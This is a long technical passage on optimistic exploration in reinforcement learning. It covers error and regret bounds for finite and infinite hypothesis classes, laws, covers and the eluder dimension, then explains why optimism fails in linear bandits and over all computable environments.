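| True hypothesis | MERL's errors | MERL's lost reward | Optimist's errors | Optimist's lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 340 | 68 |

If A is true, MERL spends 41 presses on a button that never gives a reward, while the optimist is already pressing the best one. If B is true, the optimist needs about eight times as many presses to discover this, because the button it prefers is less informative. It loses only 0.2 per press, but its total loss is almost twice MERL's loss under A.

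Pure exploration isn't always worse than optimism, because an agent that ignores how informative an action is can learn more slowly.

### An optimist with MERL's test

The 2015 article combines MERL's exclusion test with the optimistic rule. For γ = 0, the agent finds the surviving hypothesis and action with the highest predicted reward, and takes that action. It then finds the lowest reward that any surviving hypothesis predicts for that action. If the two predictions differ by more than ε/4, the agent scores both hypotheses as MERL would, and drops one if its sum reaches the threshold.

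The proof that this works is simpler than the one for MERL. Let U and L be the highest and lowest predictions for the chosen action among the surviving hypotheses. If the true environment has survived, the best attainable expected reward is at most U, because no surviving hypothesis predicts more than U for any action. The chosen action's expected reward is at least L, so it is within U − L of the best attainable.

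When U − L is at most ε/4, the agent can't make an ε-error. Every ε-error therefore comes with a test of two hypotheses, and MERL's lemma on exploration phases limits the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of ε-errors is at most of order N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For N = 10 and ε = 0.1, N/ε² is 1,000.

MERL has to compare the hypotheses on every policy that might be best before it can safely exploit, while the optimist only has to compare them on the action it is about to take. The optimist may therefore never rule out a false hypothesis that is completely wrong about other actions, as long as that hypothesis never makes one of them look best.

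Sunehag and Hutter conjecture that the optimist also satisfies MERL's bound for every γ between 0 and 1. They say only that this would be even harder to prove than the bound for MERL, an algorithm designed so that its bound could be proved. Adapting MERL's proof to the optimist faces at least two obstacles.

A prediction of the return over 67 steps assumes one particular policy, but an optimistic agent chooses again after every step. If it switches policies after three steps, the return it receives no longer tests the original prediction. Even the true environment's score may then differ from 0 on average, so the agent could discard that environment.

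If the designer made the agent keep its policy until the test ended, the agent could spend the rest of the test on a policy that the optimistic rule no longer selects. This would happen if the most favorable hypothesis changed during the test, as it did when the light turned red in the previous section's example.

The other obstacle arises when the agent isn't testing anything. MERL exploits only if its hypotheses agree about all the policies that might be best, and it keeps the same policy until it next explores. The optimistic agent's hypotheses are guaranteed to agree only about its current policy. It may switch to a different policy after the next step, and each switch can add a small error.

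The near-optimality lemma from the previous section limits the total to e + e/(1−γ), where e is the largest disagreement about the agent's own policy. With γ = 0.9, the hypotheses would have to agree to within ε/11 to keep the total below ε. The number of tests grows with the inverse square of the required accuracy, so requiring ε/11 instead of ε would multiply the number of tests by about 121. The lemma also requires agreement after every possible continuation of the history, which a test on the current history doesn't establish. A proof along these lines therefore might not work, and if it did, it would give a weaker bound than the conjectured one.

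Sunehag and Hutter make a similar conjecture about BayesExp. They suggest replacing its exploration phases with optimistic choices while keeping its rule for dropping hypotheses, and they expect the resulting algorithm to have a near-optimal error bound too.

Someone may have proved or refuted one or both conjectures since 2015, but no such result is easy to find among the many works that cite the article.

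## Which infinite classes have enough structure for such guarantees?

The error bounds for finite classes grow with the number of hypotheses, so they guarantee nothing when that number is infinite. Yet an infinite class can be easy to learn. Suppose a button gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. The class has one hypothesis for every number between 0 and 1, but a few hundred presses are enough to estimate the probability fairly well. The hypotheses are so closely related that evidence about one is evidence about many others. Guarantees for infinite classes need a way to measure and use this relatedness.

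### Covering a class with finitely many balls

Lattimore and colleagues measure how different two environments are by the largest difference in value that any policy can have in them, after any history:

d(ν₁, ν₂) = sup over h and π of |V(π, ν₁, h) − V(π, ν₂, h)|

A ball of radius ε around an environment contains every environment within distance ε of it. If a class is compact in this distance, finitely many such balls cover it for any ε > 0.

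Suppose γ = 0.9 and a machine's left button always gives 0.6, while its right button gives 1 with an unknown probability p and otherwise 0. If two hypotheses differ in p by 0.001, one press can change the expected value by at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, because the total discounted reward is at most 10. Adding up these changes over the discounted future multiplies the bound by 10 again, so the two hypotheses are at most 0.1 apart. Therefore 500 balls of radius 0.1, centered at p = 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, …, 0.999, cover the whole class.

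The agent can now treat each ball as one hypothesis. Lattimore and colleagues adapted MERL in this way and proved the same bound as for a finite class, except that N is the number of balls and the bound applies to errors larger than 2ε instead of ε.

The adapted algorithm gives each ball the lowest score that any environment inside it would have received. For the ball that contains the true environment, this is never more than the true environment's own score, which is 0 on average. Running the finite algorithm on only the centers of the balls would be simpler, but it could discard this ball, because the true environment is rarely a center. If the nearest center always predicts 0.1 too much, its score in MERL's test rises by 0.01 on average in each exploration phase where it makes the high prediction. With 500 balls and δ = 0.05, the score would reach the threshold after about 600,000 such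 phases, and the agent would discard the ball.

In 2012, Sunehag and Hutter proposed running their likelihood test on the centers, for an agent that only has to come within a chosen ε of the best value. They measured distance by total variation over the whole infinite future. Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states are not compact under this distance, although Sunehag and Hutter gave them as an example of a compact class. If one hypothesis puts the payoff probability at 0.5 and another at 0.501, the event "half of all presses pay in the long run" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. Their distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, and the same holds for any two different probabilities. The value-based distance avoids this problem because discounting gives almost no weight to differences that take a million steps to notice.

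A serious weakness of covers is that the number of balls can grow exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. For a machine with ten buttons of unknown payoff probability, the cover needs 500 values per button, or 500¹⁰ ≈ 10²⁷ balls. The leading factor in MERL's bound is then about 10³² for ε = 0.1. But an agent can estimate the ten probabilities one at a time, because what it learns about one button applies in every ball, whatever that ball assumes about the other nine. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for Markov decision processes, where a natural cover gives a bound exponential in the number of states, although the true dependence is at most quadratic.

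### A class with no finite bound

Without compactness, there may be no bound. For example, a machine might have a left and a right button, where at each step one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An infinite string of L's and R's lists the rewarding button for each step. The class contains every string that has only L's from some point on.

For any policy and any number n, the class contains a string for which the policy presses the wrong button at each of the first n steps. In this string, the rewarded button at each of those steps is the one the policy doesn't press, and the left button is rewarded at every later step. Always pressing the rewarded button has value 10, and a policy whose next press is wrong has value at most 9, so all n steps are ε-errors at ε = 0.5. Since n can be any number, no finite bound on the number of errors holds for the whole class.

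The class isn't compact. Take two strings that first differ at step t. Just before that step, the policy of following the first string is worth 10 in one environment and at most 9 in the other, so the two environments are at least 1 apart. A ball with a radius below ½ can therefore contain only one environment, and finitely many such balls can't cover infinitely many environments. This holds even if the strings agree for the first million steps, because the distance is the largest difference in value over all histories. It has to be defined this way to bound errors at every step.

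Pressing left forever is strongly asymptotically optimal on this class, because the R's always run out, but no single finite bound on the number of errors holds for all the strings. Lattimore and colleagues point to larger classes with worse error guarantees. For every policy, the class of all environments contains one in which that policy goes wrong infinitely often. The class of all computable environments isn't compact either, and it has no finite error bound because it contains all the strings above.

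Compactness, which Lattimore and colleagues call a key criterion, isn't a necessary one. In one example, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button never does, while a screen shows an endless string of bits that differs from one hypothesis to the next. The distance between environments takes every policy into account, including ones that no sensible agent would follow, such as pressing right forever once a bit deviates from a particular string. Such a policy has very different values in different environments, so the class isn't compact. Yet an agent that always presses left makes no errors in any of them.

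### Building environments from laws

The ten-button machine suggests that it is better to learn the parts of an environment separately. In the 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter do this for deterministic environments with what they call laws. An observation is now a list of features, such as the position of an object or the color of a light, and the reward is one of them. A law uses the history and the next action to predict some or all of the features, and in some situations it may predict none.

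A set of laws is complete if, after every history and action, at least one law predicts each feature. It is coherent if no two of its laws ever predict different values for the same feature. A complete and coherent set fixes every observation, so it defines exactly one environment. The hypothesis class consists of all environments the agent can build this way from a given list of laws.

For example, suppose each observation consists of 20 binary features that never change. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such environments, but they need only 40 laws, two for each feature. One law predicts that the feature is always 0, and the other predicts that it is always 1. Each environment uses 20 of these laws. Experience can never contradict the 20 that the true environment uses, so at most 20 contradictions are possible.

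The agent works as before, except that it deletes laws instead of whole environments. A contradicted law takes with it every environment that uses it, which in this example is half of the class. The proof for finite lists of environments then goes through almost unchanged. If T is the list of laws and l the smallest number of laws that make up an environment, the number of ε-errors is at most

(|T| − l) × (−log(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ)

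With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 921 for the 20 features. The bound based on the number of environments is about 48 million.

The 20 constant features are an easy case, because the first observation reveals all of them. A better test is a machine with 20 buttons, each of which always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, since the agent can try only one button at a time. It has the same number of environments and laws as before. Each law predicts the reward for one button and makes no prediction for the others. The optimistic agent tries buttons until one gives 1. If only the last button it tries does so, it makes 19 wrong presses, close to the limit of 20 contradictions.

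| Class | Environments | Laws | Contradictions at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buttons, each always pays 0 or 1 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 20 |
| Deterministic Markov decision process with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards | 10⁴⁰ | 400 | 360 |
| 20 buttons, exactly one of which pays | 20 | 20 | 19 |

In the Markov decision process, each law predicts where one action leads from one state. The figure of 360 is higher than necessary, because each observed transition refutes all nine wrong laws about that state and action at once. There are 40 state-action pairs, so contradictions can occur at no more than 40 steps.

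The class in the last row gains nothing from laws. Separate laws for each button would also generate machines on which several buttons give a reward, or none do. To get exactly the 20 intended environments, the designer has to use each whole environment as a single law, which is always possible but leaves the bound unchanged.

Coherence allows the agent to delete a law permanently. If laws could conflict, with a rule for which one takes precedence, a correct environment could contain a law that makes a wrong prediction but is overruled by another law. The agent could then delete only the refuted combination of laws, and the number of combinations can be exponential in the number of laws.

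The theorem assumes that the list contains laws that together make up the true environment. This is a weaker assumption than having the environment itself on the list, but someone still has to supply the laws. Sunehag and Hutter see a precedent in learning classifier systems, which John Holland developed from the 1970s on. These systems combine many simple rules that each apply in limited circumstances. They mostly predict reward instead of observations, and researchers developed them by trial and error, without such guarantees.

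### Laws that predict probabilities

Few real environments are fully deterministic. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, extend laws to random environments in several ways. The simplest keeps the laws deterministic and adds a random background, which gives probabilities for whatever the laws do not predict. These probabilities may depend on what the laws do predict. In a computer game, for example, the agent might already have a statistical model of the scenery and need laws only for the objects that move in front of it.

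The error bound for this case has the same form as before, up to the small correction l, because an observation can still refute a deterministic law. Sunehag and Hutter's example is a list of binary features, some fixed and others changing at random. Suppose there are 20 features, 8 of them random, and the agent starts with the same 40 laws as before. Both laws about a random feature fail once the feature has taken both values. With probability above 99%, this has happened to all eight after 11 steps, and the agent then relies on the background for those features. The theorem applies only from that point on, because it assumes that the true environment follows a law for every feature that still has laws in the list.

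Laws can also predict probabilities themselves. One of Sunehag and Hutter's examples uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which predicts a 1 with probability

(a + ½) / (a + b + 1)

after a ones and b zeros. After three ones and one zero, this gives 0.7. The law adapts to the data, so the agent never has to delete it. The guarantee resembles the one for an optimist with several broad beliefs. If every law dominates the true environment in what it predicts, and if after every history some combination of laws promises at least the best attainable value, the agent's gap converges to 0 with probability 1. The number of combinations is infinite even for a short list of laws, because the agent may combine them differently after each history.

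That theorem doesn't limit the number of errors. For such a limit, the agent has to be able to drop random laws, and Sunehag and Hutter only sketch how. They adapt the pairwise comparisons from the k-meteorologists problem. With k laws, these allow at most about

(k² / ε²) × log(k/δ)

significant disagreements, up to a constant. For 40 laws, k² is 1,600, which is still far below a million environments. The sketch covers coherent laws and γ = 0. Sunehag and Hutter think that k² could perhaps become k, and they expect extra difficulties for longer horizons.

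### Optimism in models with states

Algorithms for Markov decision processes used the same kind of structure long before it was described in terms of laws. MBIE and UCRL2, a later version of UCRL, keep a separate record for each combination of state and action. If the agent has tried an action 100 times in some state and it led to the goal 30 times, the true probability probably lies between about 0.2 and 0.4. The optimistic agent plans as if it were 0.4. The Markov decision processes consistent with these intervals form an infinite hypothesis class, but each new observation narrows an interval that applies to all of them.

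MBIE updates its intervals after every observation. Lattimore and colleagues describe UCRL2 as a slight improvement because it updates them only when the number of observations for some combination has doubled. The agent then rarely changes its plan, and the proof has to allow for fewer cases where an interval might fail to contain the true value.

These algorithms require the designer to know what counts as a state. Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues relaxed this requirement in 2011 and 2013. Their agent has a finite list of maps from histories to states. One map might keep only the latest observation, another the last two, and a third might also record whether a door is open. At least one map turns the problem into a Markov decision process, but the agent doesn't know which. A hypothesis combines a map with the probabilities for its states, so even a finite list of maps gives an infinite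 class. Sunehag and Hutter note in the 2015 article that these algorithms extend UCRL and its regret bounds to this larger class. The guarantees are for undiscounted average reward and assume that the agent can get from any state to any other.

Partially observable problems are harder because the agent's observations may never reveal the state. Lattimore and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Even-Dar and co-authors that the number of errors in such problems can be exponential, and that this is essentially unavoidable. For example, a combination lock with ten dials of ten positions each has ten billion combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all ten dials are right, an agent has to try half the combinations on average. A model of this lock needs only a few states, which record how many dials have been right so far, but the agent can't see them.

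Suppose instead that a light on the lock flickers slightly more often when every dial set so far is correct. The agent can then find the digits in order by testing the ten positions of each dial, which takes at most 100 settings in all. It has to repeat each test until it can distinguish the two flicker rates, but that takes hundreds of tries rather than billions.

Liu, Chung, Szepesvári and Jin (2022) turned this observation into a general result in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*. They assume that different mixtures of hidden states lead to measurably different observations, and that the problem restarts after a fixed number of steps. In each round, their agent keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within a margin β of the best, finds the policy with the highest expected reward under any of these models, and follows it to collect more data. The number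 of rounds it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem.

This is nearly the same rule that Sunehag and Hutter use for finite classes of random environments. A likelihood threshold of z corresponds to β = log(1/z), so z = 0.01 means β ≈ 4.6. In an infinite class, β must grow with the number of parameters in the model, because a more flexible model is more likely to fit the data better than the true environment does by luck.

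### Counting surprises instead of hypotheses

Covers, laws and confidence intervals each use a particular kind of structure. In 2013, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a more general measure, the eluder dimension. It replaces the number of hypotheses with the number of times an agent can try an action and still be surprised by the result, given what it saw from its earlier actions.

In the simplest case, γ = 0 and each hypothesis f gives every action x an expected reward f(x). An action x is independent of the earlier actions x₁, …, xₙ, at accuracy ε, if the class contains two hypotheses f and g with

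√( Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε and |f(x) − g(x)| > ε

The two hypotheses nearly agree about every action the agent has tried but disagree about x, so the earlier data can't determine the value of x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action is independent of its predecessors, with independence measured at the same accuracy ε′ ≥ ε throughout the sequence.

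For the machine with 20 buttons that each give a reward of 0 or 1, the eluder dimension is 20, because pressing one button gives no information about the others. If exactly one button gives a reward of 1, the dimension is 19, because the rewards of any 19 buttons determine the reward of the last. The dimension can be small even with infinitely many actions and hypotheses. Suppose an action is a point (x, y) in the plane and its expected reward is ax + by, with a and b unknown. Without noise, trying two actions that aren't on the same line through the origin is enough to determine a and b, and therefore the reward of every other action. With d unknown coefficients, the eluder dimension is roughly d log(1/ε).

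Russo and Van Roy proved that the regret of an optimistic agent over T steps is at most on the order of

√( D × log N × T )

where D is the eluder dimension and N the number of hypotheses, or the number of balls in a cover if the class is infinite. The number of hypotheses now appears only inside a logarithm. For the ten-button machine with its 10²⁷ balls, log N is about 62 and the dimension is at most on the order of 10. The bound is useless for classes in which surprises can go on for too long. The bandit with a hidden bonus that might lie almost anywhere is of this kind, because each failed attempt to find the bonus says little about the remaining places.

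These measures do not depend on how likely each hypothesis is. On the Alignment Forum, *Entropic Regret I* begins a series intended to replace the number of hypotheses with the entropy of the agent's prior, together with another dimension of this kind. Entropy, which measures uncertainty, is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, but only about 1.5 bits if one of them has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally. The series is eventually meant to cover agents that can delegate decisions to an adviser, a setting where an earlier bound grew as a power of the number of hypotheses. This first part proves a bound for deterministic Markov decision processes without traps.

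### When a bad action is the informative one

These bounds limit how badly an optimistic agent can do over a whole class, but they don't show that it does well in each environment. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) proves that in linear bandits, where an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, no algorithm based on optimism achieves the lowest possible long-run regret, and that such algorithms can be arbitrarily far from it.

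Their example has two coordinates and three actions, here with particular numbers:

| Action | Coordinates | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 |

The true weights are 1 and 0, but the agent has to learn them from rewards with noise of standard deviation 1. Suppose it already knows the first weight. If the second weight is w, action C is worth 0.99 + 0.02w, which is better than A if w is above 0.5, so the agent has to find out whether it is.

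Each try of B measures w directly and loses 1 unit of reward. Each try of C loses only 0.01 units, but w affects the result so little that the agent needs 2,500 tries, and loses 25 units, to learn as much as it would from one try of B. Over a million rounds, the best strategy tries B about 110 times and loses about 110 units. Without B, the agent would have to rely on C and would lose about 2,760.

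The optimist has access to B but stops using it too soon. At first w might be 2 or 3, which would make B the best action, so the optimist tries it. After about 27 tries, it is confident that w is not much above 1. This rules out B being better than A, so the optimist never chooses B again. But w could still be 0.8, which would make C the best action, so the optimist tries C some 200,000 times until it has ruled that out. With the simplest confidence bounds, it loses about 2,100 in total, roughly 19 times as much as necessary. The ratio grows without limit as C moves closer to A.

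After 27 tries, B's best case here is worse than another option's worst case, yet B is still the best option to try because it gives information about C. Sunehag and Hutter argue that an agent should ignore an option like B, but their argument treats the options as unrelated.

Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, has the same defect. Lattimore and Szepesvári call both approaches "fundamentally flawed". Algorithms that weigh an action's expected loss against the information it provides do better. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) simulates this example with several distances between A and C. Its new algorithms had much lower regret than the standard optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling. One of them did about as well as information-directed sampling, which chooses actions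 to minimize the ratio of squared expected loss to information gained.

Defenders of optimism can reasonably reply that it is close to optimal in the worst case, as Lattimore and Szepesvári concede. A loss of 2,100 over a million rounds is about 0.002 per round. It looks bad only because this problem offers a way to learn with much less loss, and an algorithm tuned to exploit such opportunities may do worse elsewhere. Lattimore and Szepesvári also admit that the practical relevance of results about the very long run can be questioned. They regard these results as a first step towards guarantees for individual problems over finite periods, which would be more useful than either worst-case or long-run results.

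Another defense of optimism applies only outside bandits. In a bandit, trying B loses one unit of reward and changes nothing else. In a general environment, an action that is bad under every hypothesis may have lasting consequences, and the optimist avoids the risk of taking such actions for information. But it takes other risks whenever a single hypothesis predicts enough reward, so this defense is at best partial.

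### Finding the optimistic hypothesis

The other main criticism is the amount of computation required, since an optimistic agent has to maximize over policies and hypotheses together. Planning alone already takes a lot of computation in general environments. With two buttons and two possible rewards, a history can continue in four ways at each step, so looking 44 steps ahead by brute force means examining 4⁴⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁶, continuations. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI has the same planning problem, but an optimistic agent must also search for the most favorable hypothesis.

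In small Markov decision processes this search is easy. The intervals for different states and actions are independent, so the agent can work backwards from the future and, for each state and action separately, shift as much probability as the data allow towards the best next state. This takes little more time than ordinary planning. In a linear bandit with a short list of actions, a simple formula gives each action's highest plausible reward. But if the actions form a continuous region, finding the best combination of action and weights is in general NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

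Laws can keep the number of errors small without making the search any easier. Even finding a single environment that the laws allow can be hard. For example, laws can encode the problem of coloring a map with three colors so that no neighboring regions match. Each region has a feature for its color and three laws, one for each color. For any two neighbors, the laws for the same color also contradict each other about some further feature, in a situation that need never arise. If other laws supply any missing predictions, the complete and coherent sets of laws correspond exactly to the valid colorings, and finding one is NP-hard. An agent with a few hundred laws might therefore need only a few hundred contradictions to learn its environment and still be unable to compute its first action.

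One response is to approximate the maximum. BOSS (best of sampled set), an algorithm for Markov decision processes by Asmuth and colleagues, draws a few hypotheses from the posterior and lets the agent combine their transition probabilities in the most favorable way. Sunehag and Hutter count it as an early example of an agent that builds environments from laws. Another common method plans in a single estimated model and adds a reward bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Thompson sampling avoids the search because it plans for only one hypothesis at a time.

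Structure can also reduce the computation needed for planning. Sunehag and Hutter recommend using deterministic laws wherever observations haven't contradicted them and probabilities only elsewhere, because a plan has to allow for fewer possible futures if most features are predictable. If only one binary feature is random instead of 20, each action has 2 possible outcomes instead of about a million. In the general case, the computation still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the theorems assume that the agent finds the true maximum. An agent that approximates it may overlook the hypothesis that would have led it to explore, and the error bounds then no longer apply.

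## Why does optimism fail over the class of all computable environments?

To avoid leaving out any possibility, a designer who knows nothing about the world may give the agent every computable environment as a hypothesis. AIXI uses this universal class, but an optimistic agent can't, because after any history some hypothesis in the class still predicts the maximum reward for every action.

### Every action looks perfect

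For any history, there is a program that stores the history, reproduces it, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. This program is a computable environment consistent with every observation so far. In it, every action has value 1/(1−γ), the highest possible. The optimistic rule therefore rates all actions equally, and the agent's choice depends entirely on how ties are broken, which hardly mattered for finite classes.

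Suppose γ = 0.9 and a machine has two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.9 and the right always gives 0.1. An optimistic agent that breaks ties in favor of the right button presses it first, since one of its hypotheses is that every press gives 1. It receives 0.1 and drops that hypothesis. But it still has the hypothesis that the first press gives 0.1 and every later press gives 1, so it presses right again. The same thing happens after every press, so it presses right forever. The agent's policy is worth 1, while pressing left forever would be worth 9. The gap is 8 at every step, so the agent isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

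Telling the agent that no reward exceeds 0.9 doesn't help. Its best hypotheses then predict a reward of 0.9 forever after either button, so the two buttons still tie.

In the class of all computable environments, every policy is optimistic, because some tie-breaking rule leads the agent to follow it. Leike reports a similar result about Pareto optimality, a common minimum standard. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard over the same class. Both standards are useless here because the class is so rich that neither rules out any policy.

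### Better tie-breaking is not enough

The designer could choose a more sensible tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the action with the highest value in a Bayes mixture. Since all actions tie at every step, this rule alone would determine every action. The agent would therefore act exactly like AIXI and stop exploring too early for the same reasons.

Optimism can also fail without any ties. Suppose again that the left button always gives 0.9. Under hypothesis n, the right button gives 0.1 before step n and 1 from step n on. The class contains hypothesis n for every positive integer n, plus the true hypothesis, under which the right button gives 0.1 forever.

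At step 1, pressing right forever is worth 10 under hypothesis 1. A policy that presses left first is worth at most 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 under any hypothesis, so the agent has to press right. It receives 0.1, which refutes hypothesis 1. At step 2, pressing right forever is worth 10 under hypothesis 2, so the agent presses right again. The same happens at every later step, and again the agent's policy is worth 1 when 9 is attainable. If the list ended at n = 20, the agent would press right 20 times and then left forever.

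The proof for finite lists fails here at only one step, where it relies on there being a last contradiction, after which the agent receives the reward its hypothesis predicted. In this example there is no last contradiction, because each time step refutes one hypothesis and leaves infinitely many others, including one that predicts the same reward for the next time step.

A Bayesian agent has some protection against this. Its prior weights add up to 1, so the weights of the hypotheses that predict a change at step n must shrink towards 0 as n grows, while the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below its starting value. The optimistic agent maximizes over hypotheses without weighting them, so the thousandth hypothesis counts as much as the first.

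### Exclusion rules over a universal class

If the class also contains random environments, the rule for dropping implausible hypotheses might remove the far-fetched ones too. With a threshold of z = 0.01 and rewards set by a fair coin flip, the likelihood rule for finite classes and two alternatives have the following effects.

| A hypothesis stays if | The true environment | Hypotheses that copy the history and then promise 1 forever |
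|---|---|---|
| its likelihood is at least 0.01 times the highest | Dropped after 7 tosses | Always some left |
| its likelihood is at least 0.01 times the mixture's | Stays with probability at least 0.99 | Always some left |
| its posterior probability is at least 0.01 | May be missing from the start | At most 100 hypotheses of any kind left |

Suppose each press gives a reward of 1 or 0 with probability ½ each. After seven presses, the true environment assigns the observed rewards a probability of 1/128, or about 0.008. But the class also contains a deterministic environment that produces exactly this sequence, so its likelihood is 1. The agent drops the true environment because its likelihood is now less than z = 0.01 times the highest. In a finite class the probability of this error is limited, but here it happens whatever the rewards are. Lowering z to one in a million only delays it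 until the 20th press.

The agent doesn't find a lasting replacement either. At each toss, any hypothesis gives at least one of the two outcomes a probability of ½ or less. That outcome occurs half the time, and whenever it does, the hypothesis's likelihood falls by at least half. With probability 1, the agent therefore eventually drops each hypothesis in the class. But it never runs out of hypotheses, because at any time some deterministic environments fit all the tosses so far.

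The agent discards an environment once the mixture's likelihood reaches 100 times that environment's. By the same gambler argument as for finite classes, the probability that this ever happens to the true environment is at most 0.01, however many hypotheses there are.

An infinite class has no smallest prior weight, so no constant factor bounds the difference between this rule and the likelihood rule. But comparing with the mixture doesn't remove the hypotheses that cause the ties. A deterministic environment that reproduces the history has likelihood 1, and the mixture assigns no history a probability above 1. The agent therefore keeps every such environment until an observation contradicts it, and all actions still tie.

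Requiring a minimum posterior probability removes the advantage of hypotheses that copy the observed data, because a hypothesis's posterior probability is its prior weight times its likelihood, divided by the mixture's likelihood. A program that reproduces a typical sequence of coin tosses needs about one bit per toss, so under a prior that favors short programs, its weight falls about as fast as the true environment's likelihood. Posterior probabilities also add up to 1, so at most 100 hypotheses can meet a minimum of 0.01.

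The true environment may not be among those the agent considers. Under AIXI's prior, any environment whose shortest program has 7 bits or more has a prior weight below 0.01, so a cutoff of 0.01 excludes practically every environment of interest.

The machine whose right button may change at step n shows the effect of this threshold. In this example, the hypothesis that the button never changes has weight ½, and the hypothesis that it changes at step n has weight 1/(2n(n+1)), so the weights add up to 1. Of the hypotheses in which the button changes, only those up to n = 6 start at or above 0.01. If the button never changes, the agent presses right six times and left from then on. It loses 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 units of reward, far less than it would lose by pressing right forever.

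But suppose the right button changes at step 20. That hypothesis has a prior weight of about 0.001, so the agent never considers it and presses left forever, receiving 0.9 per step when it could have 1. Letting hypotheses return when their posterior probability rises only extends the search from six presses to nine. After that, the agent presses left, which gives 0.9 under every hypothesis, so the probabilities stop changing. With z = 0.0001, the agent presses right at least 70 times before it gives up, but for any fixed z, the change may come too late for the agent to find it.

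A designer who knew that the true environment had a prior weight of at least w could set z = 0.01w and keep that environment with probability 0.99. But at most 1/w environments have a weight that large, so this designer could have started with a finite class.

An optimist must therefore limit which hypotheses it considers at any one time, but any fixed limit excludes almost the whole class. So Sunehag and Hutter give the optimist a finite set of hypotheses that grows over time. They note that a Bayesian agent can work with the whole countable class at once.

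### Optimism about missing probability

AIXI's mixture suggests another possible limit. No algorithm can determine which programs will produce predictions forever, so the mixture also has to include programs that stop. The probabilities it assigns to the next observation can therefore sum to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines how to interpret this missing probability. Its mathematical treatment of sequences that stop follows a suggestion in the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024).

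Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. The agent then has a set of beliefs, one for each way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures, and values each policy by its worst case over the set. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, both interpretations give the same values, because the worst possible future is one without reward.

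The interpretations can differ if every reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each use has a probability of ½ of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weight of a reward starts at ½ and halves with every step, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. The results for always choosing the risky action are as follows.

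| Interpretation of the missing probability | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case (a reward of 1 at every later step) | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, best case (a reward of 2 at every later step) | 2 |

An agent chooses the safe action if it expects the risky one to kill it, but it chooses the risky action if it is only uncertain about the outcome, even when it assumes the worst.

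Wyeth and Hutter say that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, but they don't study an optimistic version. An optimist that took the best case over this set of beliefs would not rate all actions equally. Every belief in the set gives each event at least as much probability as the mixture does, so the optimist can assign only the missing probability to a perfect future. If 2% is missing and γ = 0.9, the best and worst cases differ by at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

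Such an optimist probably would not explore enough, because the missing probability depends on how many programs stop, which may have little to do with how well the agent knows an action.

### What no computable agent can do

Optimism causes the failures on the two-button machines. An agent that usually presses the button that has given more reward, and occasionally tries the other, would do much better when the left button always gives 0.9 and the right button 0.1. But over the class of all deterministic computable environments, some guarantees are impossible for many non-optimistic agents too. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in this class.

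The proof constructs an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program to compute which action the agent will take. If there are two actions, the environment gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent therefore always receives 0, although a policy that always took the other action would receive 1 at every step. The environment is computable because the agent is. The proof works for any way of discounting. It does not depend on the optimist's ties, since those ties would remain even if the agent had unlimited computing power.

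Lattimore and Hutter give several reasons not to take the result too seriously. The environment is adversarial and about as complex as the agent, and the world in general doesn't seem to be like that. The exception is an environment that is itself a learning agent, which could lead to an arms race in complexity. The impossibility also depends on the size of the class. If a program can list all the environments in a class, a computable agent that uses random numbers can be weakly asymptotically optimal in it. Their example is the class of deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards.

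They thought random numbers were unlikely to be enough for the full class as well, but left the question open. A variation on their proof rules it out if a program can compute the agent's action probabilities after every history. The environment then gives a reward of 1 for whichever action is less likely. Apart from rounding errors, the agent receives at most ½ per step on average, when it could receive 1.

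### Why no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal

No deterministic agent, computable or not, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for every computable discount function. Their argument resembles Orseau's proof about Bayesian agents, but it doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decisions.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the left button always gives 0.5, and the right button always gives 0. Whenever the agent starts a run of three presses on the right button, its gap is at least 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.355. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, its gap converges to 0, so there is a step T after which it never starts such a run.

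Now consider a second environment, identical to the first except that if the agent presses right three times in a row after step T, the right button gives a reward of 1 on every later press. The agent sees the same rewards as before, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the difference. After step T, its policy is worth at most 5, while pressing right forever is worth at least 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the gap stays above 2 forever.

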